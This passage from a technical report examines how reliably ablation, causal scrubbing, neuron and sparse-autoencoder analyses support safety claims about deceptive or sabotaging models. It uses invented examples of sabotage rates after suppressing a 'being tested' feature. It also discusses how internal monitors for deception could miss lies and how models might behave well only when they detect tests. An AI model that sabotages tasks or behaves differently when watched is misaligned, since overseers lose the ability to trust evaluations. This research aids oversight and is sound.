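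The search settings also affected which circuit was found. Méloux and colleagues tried seven combinations of settings on a year-prediction task in the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. Six of the resulting circuits disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts, but their overlap with a typical circuit ranged from 0.09 to 1.

Some of these circuits were poor explanations, so their instability doesn't show that good circuits are unstable. On the indirect-object task, the circuits for the same Llama model gave a different answer from the model on at least 69% of prompts. But most of Bayat Makou and colleagues' circuits were accurate, and those varied too.

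This matters most for a developer who plans to monitor certain components because a search selected them, since another run might have selected others.

### Causal scrubbing

The tests described so far check whether a circuit can do the task, but not whether researchers are right about what each part does. Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests both.

Researchers using causal scrubbing start with an explanation that specifies which components matter (the circuit) and what information each one carries. They then replace activations throughout the model with activations from other prompts. Replacements outside the circuit can come from any prompt, but those inside it must come from a prompt that matches the original in whatever the explanation says the component represents. If the explanation is right, these changes should make no difference to the model's performance.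 *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which presents a theoretical framework for such tests, points out that causal scrubbing intervenes on every connection in the network, including those in the circuit.

A circuit can pass mean ablation and fail this test. Suppose researchers believe that a head in the indirect-object circuit signals only the position of the repeated name. In the usual example sentence about Mary and John, the repeated name is "John", the second of the two. To scrub the head, they replace its activation with one from "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to", where the repeated name is also second. If the head signals only position, the model should still answer "Mary". But if the head signals which name to avoid, the replacement activation carries the signal for "Tom", which weakens the model's suppression of "John".

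Mean ablation wouldn't reveal that the researchers' explanation of the circuit is wrong. It replaces only the components outside the circuit, so the head still processes the real sentence and sends the correct signal, whatever that signal is, and the circuit still does the task.

A developer could apply the same idea to a feature that supposedly represents being tested. Swapping its activation between two prompts that the model recognises as tests should not change the model's behaviour. If it does, the feature probably also carries other information, such as the subject of the test.

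Few researchers run the full version of causal scrubbing, which treats every path through the model separately. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so Miller and colleagues left the full version out of their experiments. Conmy and colleagues describe ACDC as a restricted form of causal scrubbing, in which the only possible explanations are that a connection matters or that it doesn't.

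Passing causal scrubbing doesn't prove an explanation correct either. Bereska and Gavves rank it as the least strict of three formal tests. Scrubbing swaps in only activations that should be equivalent under the explanation, so it doesn't check whether an activation with a different meaning would change the output as the explanation predicts. Interchange interventions, the other popular validation method Barez and colleagues list, do check this.

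### What should a developer report?

An assessor who receives only a score, such as a faithfulness of 0.9, can't tell which of these problems affect it. The table lists what the developer should report with the score. It uses an invented example in which a developer suppresses a model's feature that represents being tested, then counts the model's acts of sabotage.

| What to report | Invented example |
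|---|---|
| The intervention, including the replacement value and the reason for it | The feature at one layer, set at every token to its average over 5,000 deployment conversations |
| The inputs, and which of them the developer used to find the feature | 600 sabotage tests, none of which the developer used to find the feature |
| The metric, with failures counted separately | Sabotage in 4 runs before the intervention and 31 after |
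| A random baseline | Between 2 and 9 acts of sabotage for 95 of 100 random features from the same layer |
| Variation between runs, samples and methods | Between 26 and 35 acts of sabotage across five random seeds, and between 22 and 38 across three other replacement values |

The results depend on whether the metric can detect an ablation's effect. GPT-2 small got 0% of the arithmetic problems right in Huang's experiments, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. On the copying task it got 99.5% right, and an ablation could greatly reduce its confidence without changing any answers. Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the right answer, which can change in both cases. For the same reason, a developer whose model commits no sabotage before or after an intervention should also report how likely the model was to choose sabotage.

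Ablation experiments need random baselines because removing almost any component can hurt performance. Huang used half of the copying prompts to select the five heads with the largest effects, then measured those heads on the other half. Ablating one of them lowered the log-probability by 0.41 on average, compared with 0.03 for random heads and 0.05 for other heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random sets of either kind matched the selected five.

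Huang also checked whether the five heads mattered more for copying than for arithmetic. The first result was suggestive: random heads had a 7.8% chance of producing a difference that large. Huang then committed to a single repeat with more prompts, and the figure rose to 27%. The heads clearly affected copying, but there was no good evidence that they were specific to it.

Méloux and colleagues suggest repeating the circuit search on at least 100 resampled datasets and calling the circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 0.8, a threshold they describe as tentative. Overlap measures a circuit's structure, so the developer should report separately how much its performance varies. Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting how often the circuit agrees with the model separately for the model's right and wrong answers, at several circuit sizes chosen before the final test.

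If the developer also records the choice of replacement value, prompts and metric before running the experiment, and reports every version they run, the assessor can see whether the conclusion depends on one of these choices.

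## Are single neurons the right thing to intervene on?

Even a carefully run ablation is hard to interpret if the ablated component does several jobs, such as representing both deception and an unrelated concept. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated. Barez and colleagues' definition also requires that changing the neuron's activation affect the model's behaviour for each of those concepts.

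### Why one neuron does several jobs

The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons, so features have to share neurons. Sharing causes little interference as long as only a few features are active at a time.

Suppose a layer has three neurons and stores four features. Each feature, when active, adds its own pattern to the neurons:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
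|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| C | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| D | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Later layers read a feature by multiplying each neuron's activation by the matching number in the feature's row, adding the results and dividing by 3. When only A is active, the activations are (1, 1, 1), so the reading is 1 for A and −0.33 for each of the other features, which later layers can treat as absent.

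Ablating neuron 1 by setting it to 0 lowers the reading for A to (0 + 1 + 1) / 3, or 0.67. The same happens to B, C or D when one of them is the active feature, so the ablation weakens all four features by a third and removes none of them. But if another prompt activates A and B together, the activations are (2, 0, 0), and ablating neuron 1 removes both.

If A represents deception, a developer who ablates neuron 1 and sees the model lie less often can't tell whether the change to A or to one of the other features caused this. Ablating A's direction works much better. It reduces the reading for A to 0, while the reading for B, C or D, when that feature is active alone, falls only from 1 to 0.89. This is the main argument for intervening on directions, but it assumes researchers know which direction to remove.

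Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that neurons can become polysemantic even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own, so finding polysemantic neurons doesn't prove that superposition is the cause.

### Small circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues think researchers gave up too early on building circuits from neurons. Most had avoided it for several years because of polysemanticity. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on subject–verb agreement, using four kinds of sentence. For example, the model has to continue "The athlete that the managers like" with "does" rather than "do". They chose neurons using 300 pairs of sentences for each kind and tested them on 40 more.

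About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, matching the best circuits made of learned features. Much of the improvement came from measuring each neuron before the model mixed the neurons in its layer together. Earlier comparisons had used the layer's output, after the mixing, and their circuits were about 100 times larger. The test covered only neurons, so the attention heads kept running throughout.

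Arora and colleagues also traced how the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" On this question, 257 neurons had high attribution scores, and the researchers sorted 23 with especially meaningful descriptions into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Steering five of the groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model name the capitals of other states. Steering the sixth group, "state", did not change the top answer. On most of 50 such questions, steering a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

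This is good evidence that some neurons have understandable functions. But the researchers chose these 23 partly because they were easy to describe. A developer who wanted to show that nothing else was going on would have to explain the other 234 as well.

More recent work searches for groups of neurons without choosing a task first. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B on ten million prompts and looked for neurons that repeatedly mattered together. They found thousands of groups, including one of six neurons in six different layers that makes the model choose a word starting with a vowel after "an".

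On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", the model gave its top word an average probability of 0.57. Ablating the six neurons changed that probability by an average of 0.42. Keeping those six and four others that matter on many kinds of prompt, while ablating the remaining 86,006 neurons in those layers, changed it by only 0.08.

Ablating any one of the six has almost no effect, because the others still push in the same direction. Testing them one at a time would have missed their importance, as with the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

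The groups also cover a small part of what the model does. A group accounted for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, and of twelve or more layers on 3.3%. The example groups handle grammar, formatting, copying and arithmetic. Shilov and colleagues suggest that some of the remaining computation may not be concentrated in a few neurons, though their search could also have missed groups.

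*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found that a neuron's strongest activations are about as easy to interpret as those of a learned feature, but its weaker activations are more mixed. Researchers usually label a neuron by looking at the text that activates it most, but ablating the neuron removes its weaker activations too. If a neuron labelled "deception" also has other functions when it activates weakly, ablating it would disrupt those as well.

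### Safety neurons

Choosing "does" over "do" is very different from behaving safely. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for the neurons responsible for safe answers in three models with about 7 billion parameters each. They compared each model before and after safety training and ranked its neurons by how much their activations had changed. Then, as the earlier version wrote answers, they replaced the top-ranked neurons' activations at every step with those from the safety-trained version.

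Copying 20,000 neurons, 2.9% to 5.7% of the total, recovered over 90% of the safety-trained version's safety score. Copying the same number of random neurons from the same layers had no effect. The effect was weaker on HarmBench, a separate set of harmful requests, where copying the neurons closed 71% to 82% of the gap between the two versions.

This experiment is a form of denoising, so it tests whether the neurons are sufficient to make the answers safer, not whether a safety-trained model would become dangerous without them. The training method also made this kind of result more likely. It could only scale neurons' activations up or down, so the whole difference between the two versions had to pass through neurons. It's still informative that such a small share of them was enough, but developers usually adjust all of a model's weights, and Chen and colleagues say they don't know how that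 would affect their finding.

The name "safety neurons" also overstates how specific these neurons are to safety. About 15,000 of them were among the neurons that changed most when the researchers trained the model to be helpful. When the researchers copied those neurons' activations from the helpful model into the safe one, the safe model became more helpful and less safe. The top neurons also promoted words and symbols unrelated to safety, such as words about food, conjunctions and closing brackets.

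Later studies disagree about how stable such sets of neurons are. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested four other methods for locating the parts of a model responsible for safety, including one that selects neurons. That method was run on ten datasets of harmful requests. Depending on the model, the neurons it selected every time made up 48% to 62% of those it selected at least once. When neurons that also mattered for harmless requests were excluded, the figure fell to between 14% and 19%. Most of the neurons that seemed specific to safety therefore depended on which dataset was used.

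*NeST* (2026), which selects neurons with a simple classifier, reports much better agreement, with an average overlap of 90% between the sets from two datasets. This doesn't directly contradict the lower agreement among ten sets, because two sets can agree more easily and the selection methods differ. But a developer who wants to monitor or protect safety neurons would still need to repeat the search on several datasets.

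The search may also need several rounds. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), a study of ten models that process images and text, repeats its search to expose backup neurons that compensate for those already found. The later rounds find more neurons. A single search is enough to support a claim that certain neurons affect safety, but not that they are the only ones.

### What learned features add

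Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each activation as a sum of a few learned directions, try to recover the features themselves. In the standard version, training minimises:

loss = reconstruction error + λ × total feature activation

The reconstruction error measures how far the sum is from the original activation. The other term penalises using many features, and λ sets the balance between the two. A transcoder works similarly, but it predicts a neuron layer's output from that layer's input, so its features describe what the layer does.

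Learned features are often much more specific to one concept than neurons are, especially when the concept is narrow. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases, picking the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected each one. Judging by the text that activated each most strongly, the transcoder feature responded to the phrase in 75.6% of cases, and the neuron almost never did. Neurons did better in a larger model that uses different groups of neurons for different inputs, but still matched only 20.1% of the phrases. If a model represents a dangerous plan this narrowly, an experiment on neurons could easily miss it.

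The drawback of using directions is that they reconstruct the model's activations only approximately. Barez and colleagues describe a test on an 18-layer model in which researchers replaced every neuron layer with the output of transcoders that span several layers. The altered model's top prediction matched the original's on only about half of the prompts. To ablate a feature without this loss, researchers can subtract its direction from the original activation and leave everything else unchanged. But then the part of the activation that the autoencoder did not reconstruct stays in the model, and it might still carry some information about deception.

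A learned feature can also miss cases it should cover. Suppose an autoencoder has one feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short". Because training rewards using few features, the "short" feature may also encode the first letter, so the general feature doesn't activate on "short". Barez and colleagues call this absorption. A deception feature could likewise activate on most lies but not on lies about test results, because a narrower feature for test results has absorbed that case. Ablating the general feature would not affect those lies, and a monitor that relied on it would miss them.

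### Do two training runs find the same features?

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random starting weights. For an autoencoder with 131,000 features on a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% appeared in both runs. They conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up the activations but not a complete list of what the model uses.

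The features that recur across runs seem to matter most. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that these stable features carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict the next word. Unstable features have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text. But they aren't just noise, because different runs tend to find the same small region of the activation space and divide it into features differently.

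This is reassuring for common behaviours, but less so for the features of high concern in the ASL-4 sketch. Those features should almost never activate, and rare features are the most likely to change between runs. A developer who reports a rare deception feature should train several autoencoders and show whether and how the feature changes between them. If each run divides the same region of activation space differently, ablating the whole region would make more sense than arguing over which direction in it is the deception feature.

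Many of the stable features closely match single neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoders trained from different starting weights on one layer of Gemma 3 4B. In a transcoder with about 32,000 features, roughly 9,800 had a close match in the other run, and about 7,600 of those closely matched a single neuron. Across 13 public transcoders, features that match neurons account for around half of feature activations in late layers, but a much smaller share in early ones. When they kept only each layer's most active neurons and added a small trained correction, the resulting model predicted the original's output better than transcoders did. The transcoders reconstructed the layers' activations more accurately, so some of what they had learned apparently made little difference to the model's behaviour.

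Good scores on the usual tests don't show whether a feature is really part of the model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained autoencoders with versions in which some parts stayed at or near their random starting values. One of these versions explained only 6% less of the variation in a model's activations than its fully trained counterpart. A developer who relies on a deception feature should therefore train a partly random autoencoder, pick its best candidate for deception in the same way, and check whether ablating that candidate works just as well.

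Neither neurons nor learned features are the right unit for every experiment. Neurons are exact parts of the model and don't change when someone reruns an analysis, but learned features can isolate concepts that no neuron isolates. To support a claim about an effect, a developer can use whichever unit gives the larger and more specific effect on new prompts. A claim that a behaviour always depends on one feature is harder to support, because both units leave a lot of the model unaccounted for.

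### Models built to be readable

Another approach is to train a model so that its parts are easier to separate. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), researchers at OpenAI trained small models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many neurons.

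On 20 simple coding tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has nine connections and relies mainly on two neurons. One detects a quotation mark of either kind, and the other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where the model uses it to choose the closing mark.

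A second circuit measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list should dilute the average and make the model close the brackets wrongly. The full model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. An assessor should give a prediction like this more weight than a high faithfulness score, because the researchers used the explanation to predict a new failure and then found it.

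The circuits also passed two ablation tests. The model could still do the tasks when everything outside the circuit was mean-ablated, and did badly when only the circuit was ablated. But Gao and colleagues state that the circuits "are not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing", which tests an explanation by swapping activations it treats as equivalent. These swaps preserved performance on some tasks but not others. Replacing the supposedly irrelevant parts with real activations from other text was also a much harder test than replacing them with averages.

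Some researchers argue that mean ablation is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is, because unusual activations generally hurt performance. That is plausible, though the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small scored higher with mean ablation than with resample ablation. If explanations of models built to be interpretable don't fully pass their tests, a developer shouldn't assume that an explanation of deception in an ordinary model would.

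These models are also impractical as replacements. They need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues doubt that they will ever match the most capable models. Some of their neurons still have several functions, especially on harder tasks. The more realistic use is to train a sparse model alongside an existing one, with a translation between their activations at each layer. In an early test, the researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model's activations, which made that model much more likely to use the other mark. They suggest doing this for a narrow set of tasks, such as those involving deception, and using the results in safety cases, but they have not yet shown that it works for anything so complicated.

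### Can a direction work without being the model's own?

Researchers often find a direction by adjusting it until patching along it changes the output as they want. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that this can produce an illusion, in which the patch works through a route the unmodified model doesn't use. The direction mixes a part of the activation that later layers ignore with a part that would affect them but normally stays the same. Makelov and colleagues found examples in the indirect-object task and in factual recall.

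Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that this definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers explanations that most people would accept. They attributed the examples found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. The first objection has some merit, because a genuine feature spread over many neurons will often include a part that has no effect on later layers, and that alone is no reason to reject the feature.

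The two sides disagree about what to call an illusion, but a developer can check for the problem directly. Suppose patching along a direction makes a deceptive model honest. The developer should isolate the part of the direction that later layers respond to and check whether activations along that part already differ between honest and deceptive answers when nobody intervenes. If they don't, the patch controls deception, but not through the mechanism that normally produces it. The direction might still be useful for steering the model, but it would be a poor basis for a monitor, which has to recognise deception in an unaltered model.

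A more general problem affects causal abstraction, the framework in which researchers match parts of a network to the steps of a simpler algorithm. They use a mapping to translate the network's activations into the algorithm's variables, then change a variable through the mapping and check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts. A single direction gives a very simple mapping, in which the variable is a weighted sum of activations.

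In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that almost any algorithm can be matched to almost any network if the mapping between them can be arbitrarily complicated. They also found mappings that perfectly matched an algorithm for the indirect-object task to language models with random weights, which can't do the task.

If every prompt produces a slightly different activation, a mapping can work like a lookup table that labels each activation "honest" or "deceptive" however the researcher likes. When the researcher changes a label, the table can return whichever activation leads to the required output, so the network passes the test entirely because of the mapping.

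A claim to have found the deception feature therefore depends on how the feature is mapped to the model's activations, as well as on the test. If a developer uses a large neural network to read deception from the activations, a good result might reflect what that network learned rather than what the model represents. The developer could check this by applying the same method to a randomised copy of the model, or to an arbitrary label that the model is unlikely to represent. If the method succeeds there too, its success on the real model is not evidence of a deception feature.

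Allowing only single directions reduces this risk but can miss part of how a model represents a concept. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that models represent some concepts in ways that no single direction captures. They also warn that a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests may be only one of several ways the model represents refusal. The same could be true of deception, so a developer who finds one direction that controls it on the tested prompts has found at most one deception feature and can't assume it is the only one.

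## Do findings from small models and narrow tasks hold for frontier models?

Most of the experiments described so far used models with at most about 8 billion parameters, often on tasks with a single right answer, such as a name. A safety case for a frontier model concerns a much larger system that does open-ended work, sometimes for people who want to misuse it. To use the experiments there, a developer has to cross four gaps:

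1. size: from a small model to a large one
2. inputs: from test prompts to the prompts that arrive in deployment
3. task: from a narrow task to open-ended behaviour
4. origin: from a model organism to a model whose flaw arose by itself.

A developer can avoid the size gap by experimenting directly on the frontier model, if the methods work on it. The other three gaps remain whichever model the developer uses.

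### Larger models

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind tested whether circuit analysis works on a large model, the 70-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla. It has 5,120 attention heads, compared with 144 in GPT-2 small. The task was to answer multiple-choice questions by giving the letter of the right answer. The team could not have studied this ability in a smaller version of Chinchilla, because the 7-billion-parameter version chose the right letter only 26% of the time, barely better than guessing, while the largest version was right 68% of the time. A dangerous ability that appears only in the largest models would likewise have to be studied in those models.

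The methods found a small set of 45 components (32 attention heads and 13 neuron layers) that accounted for 80% of the direct effect in favour of the right letter. Patching all 45 from one question into another recovered most of the model's performance. But these components are only the last stage of the circuit, and Lieberum and colleagues had only preliminary evidence about the earlier stages. Some measurements also conflicted. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, which the team could not explain.

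A method can work on a large model even if findings from small models don't carry over to it. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tested whether findings carry over by extracting circuits for four simple tasks from Pythia models of different sizes, at many points during training. On the indirect-object task, models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters used much the same procedure, which stayed stable once it had formed.

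The heads that carried out the procedure changed during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began moving names after about 4 billion tokens and stopped after about 30 billion. Other heads took over such roles, and the model's performance held steady. Circuit size also tended to increase with model size, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the task.

The models also differed. The 160-million-parameter model did not use one type of attention head that the larger models used. Heads that lower the scores of names already in the sentence make the right answer less likely in GPT-2 small but more likely in Pythia.

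A finding about a procedure is more likely to carry over than a finding about a particular attention head. A developer who monitors particular components would need to validate the monitor again after any further training. Training a model against an internal monitor can also change the model's representations.

Tigges and colleagues caution that harder tasks may allow more varied solutions, and that the Pythia models share a design and training data. They studied only the initial training on text, but developers train frontier models further to follow instructions and behave safely.

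### Attribution graphs on a production model

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. It used attribution graphs, which map how features influence one another and the model's answer on a single prompt. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, had developed the method on an 18-layer model.

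To build a graph, the researchers replace the model's neuron layers with a substitute made of 30 million learned features. Anything the features don't reproduce goes into "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. The attention patterns come from the original model, so the graph doesn't explain them. The researchers then remove the less important parts, group related features and test the resulting explanation by intervening on the real model.

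For example, they asked Claude to complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph contained a group of features for Texas between "Dallas" and "Austin". When they suppressed these features and activated features for California, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". Arora and colleagues later gave Llama 3.1 8B the same question and found a similar intermediate step for Texas, using neurons instead of learned features. This is modest evidence that the finding transfers, because the two groups used different models and different units of analysis.

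Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects of the interventions, so they couldn't adjust the explanation to fit the results. But some of the checks could not have failed, because in the earlier layers, the way they intervened guaranteed that some effects would match the graph. They therefore gave most weight to changes in the model's answers.

The graphs gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from those successes. Even in these cases, the explanations capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They call the examples "existence proofs", or evidence that a mechanism operates in a certain context. That is enough for an effect claim about a particular prompt. A developer claiming that a mechanism is absent would also have to account for the remaining prompts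 and for the error nodes.

Many detailed circuit studies from 2026, including those by Arora and colleagues and by Shilov and colleagues, still used models much smaller than Chinchilla 70B.

### Why a circuit may not work on other inputs

In Lieberum and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, the answers were always labelled A to D, so the second item was always B. A head that selects the second item would behave exactly like one that selects the letter B, and no experiment on those questions could tell them apart.

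The team therefore changed the questions. They had proposed that certain heads find the right item by its place in the list, and had built a simplified version of those heads that worked as well as the original on normal questions. The simplified heads also worked with different punctuation or without the introductory sentence, but they recovered only a third to a half of the performance when the labels were random capital letters. When the labels were the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did badly, and the heads seemed to contribute nothing. The heads apparently respond partly to an item's place in the list and partly to the letter itself.

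A set of similar prompts can mislead in other ways. If a model has two mechanisms for a task, the prompts may trigger only one of them. They may also never activate a component that changes the answer on other prompts, in which case the search would find no evidence for including it.

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on tasks such as matching nested brackets and completing code, then simplified the models' internal representations, for instance by clustering them. The simplified models matched the originals better on inputs like the training data than on inputs that differed systematically from it.

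Sometimes the original model handled the new inputs and the simplified version failed, and sometimes the simplified version did better. The second kind of mismatch is more dangerous in a safety case, because an assessor who trusted the simplified version would expect the model to behave better than it does. Friedman and colleagues didn't test circuits found by ablation, but a circuit is also a simplification that researchers choose because it matches the model on certain inputs.

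There is similar evidence for the indirect-object circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a 2024 study by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso in which the circuit failed systematically on some harmless inputs. They also cite Franco and colleagues (2026), who traced a separate circuit for each prompt and found that the circuits fell into families. This suggests some differences between circuits reflect different sentence templates.

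Some changes of input matter less. Bayat Makou and colleagues found different circuits for copying rare and common words, but the circuits mostly worked on both. They found the same pattern in a smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement. But replacing common words with rare ones is a mild change compared with moving from tests to deployment. If the model can detect tests, researchers could even find a mechanism that operates only when it detects one.

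### Behaviour in the wild

Open-ended behaviour is harder to study because it is rarely a choice between two words. A model can sabotage a project in many ways and over hundreds of steps, so there may be no single token at which to measure a logit difference and no obvious second prompt to patch from.

Anthropic's CHIVE study tested whether interpretability tools help explain behaviour that nobody had planted or chosen in advance. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected 30 model responses to each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real chatbot conversations. An AI investigator looked for unexpected behaviour and tried to find its cause by editing the prompt and collecting another 30 responses.

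In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second. Gemma wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, but the true range is 2 to 11. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30, so the names had misled the model.

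Karvonen and colleagues turned these experiments into a prediction test. An AI agent read the original conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour's rate by at least 30 percentage points. To keep the answers clear, they used only edits that had changed the rate by at least 50 points or by no more than 15. After further quality checks, 1,294 claims about Gemma remained.

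Some agents could also use one of three tools that read the model's activations, up to five times per claim. The first was an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations. The second was a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in words. The third was a sparse autoencoder with a written label for each feature. Each score below is the chance that an agent rated a random true claim as more likely than a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

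| Agent | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the agents, and two of the tools made Gemini clearly worse. The tools didn't help with a second model, Qwen3-8B, either. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night tuning the instructions and settings for each tool, without success.

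The tools did change the agents' answers. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the agent, each tool reversed 8% to 16% of them, usually to a prediction that the edit would have no effect. This made the agent more accurate when the edit had no effect and less accurate when it did. The tools usually picked up both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never a causal link between them. Karvonen and colleagues checked the natural-language autoencoder's output for 479 claims in which the edit did change the behaviour, and found an explicit statement of the cause in only three.

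The tools could also mislead. In one case, a user asked about the goals that video streamers set but didn't name a channel. Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the agent wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

### What CHIVE means for ablation

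CHIVE tested tools that read activations, but did not test ablation, patching or steering. Karvonen and colleagues excluded interventions because the right answers came from experiments on the model, and an agent that could intervene might come close to running those experiments itself. The result is therefore not evidence that ablation fails, and if anything it strengthens the case for intervening. In their blog post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues write that causal claims based on activation-reading tools count only as "suggestive evidence", and that researchers should ideally check them by changing the prompt or the activations.

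Changing the prompt is often easier than ablation. A complete CHIVE investigation cost one or two dollars and required no access to the model's internals. Ablation is more useful when nobody can write a clean edit to the prompt. Samuel Marks, who supervised the study, gives an example in a comment on its forum version, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*. To find out whether a model refrained from serious harm only because it recognised a test, researchers would ideally make the test more realistic, but a convincing opportunity to kill someone is very hard to stage. Marks considers CHIVE a fair test of interpretability tools and became less confident in them because of it, but he thinks cases like this one offer a stronger argument for interpretability.

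The behaviours in CHIVE were also simpler than the ones in a safety case. Karvonen and colleagues describe most of them as fairly simple, and give a coding mistake and an unusual choice in a short story as examples. Each behaviour occurred in at least 30% of responses. Karvonen and colleagues also found that more capable models produced fewer behaviours with a concrete cause.

A developer could still measure behaviour the way CHIVE did. CHIVE used one fixed yes-or-no question for each behaviour, such as whether the response misstates the function's range, and had another model answer it for every response. This method could measure how often a behaviour occurs before and after an ablation, without a logit difference. Measuring rare behaviours would require many more responses. If a model commits sabotage once in 1,000 attempts, a set of 30 responses will contain no sabotage 97% of the time.

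### Planted flaws and natural ones

The three tools in CHIVE had all worked on model organisms. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this is because a planted flaw often shows up as a concept that doesn't belong in the conversation. For example, researchers have trained models to keep a word secret, and one way to find the word is to look for an active concept that appears nowhere in the prompt. The behaviours in CHIVE had causes in the prompt, such as a parameter name, so nothing stood out.

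How researchers plant a flaw also matters. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 model organisms from two models with about a billion parameters each. Each had one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. The researchers used seven training methods and adjusted them so that organisms with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then tried to discover the quirks with four interpretability methods, including activation oracles and a form of steering.

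An AI investigator using activation oracles identified the quirk 41% of the time on average, but only 11% of the time in organisms that had acquired it during a normal stage of training, through changes to the data the original developers had used. This is closer to how a flaw might arise by itself. Szablewski and colleagues also trained 96 "students", new models that learned a quirk by imitating the answers of a model that already had it. In students of the trained organisms, the investigator identified the quirk 16% of the time.

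No simple rule predicted which organisms' quirks would be hard to find. Mixing unrelated text into the training data made the quirk harder to find in two of eight comparisons, easier in two and about the same in four. The ranking of training methods differed between quirks and between the two underlying models.

The best results also generally required comparing the model with a version that lacked the quirk. Developers have such a version if they planted the flaw themselves, but may not if it arose during ordinary training.

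The study used harmless quirks in tiny models, and it measured how easily the methods revealed a quirk, not whether ablating a feature removed it. The results are still relevant to ablation because a developer has to find the right feature before ablating it. If the developer tests the search only on model organisms whose quirks are easy to find, the results will overstate the chance of finding a natural flaw. Three model organisms made with the same training method also provide less evidence than three made with different methods.

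### What would count as evidence of transfer?

The most direct evidence would come from repeating the same intervention across each gap, with the predictions fixed beforehand. Consider a developer who finds a direction that represents being tested and claims that suppressing it reveals how a model would behave in real use. The developer could run these tests:

| Gap | Where to repeat the intervention | Result that would count against transfer |
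|---|---|---|
| Size | Several sizes of model from at least two families, plus the deployed model | The effect shrinks or reverses as models grow |
| Inputs | Recorded deployment conversations, and prompts designed to break the explanation | The effect appears only on prompts like those used to find the direction |
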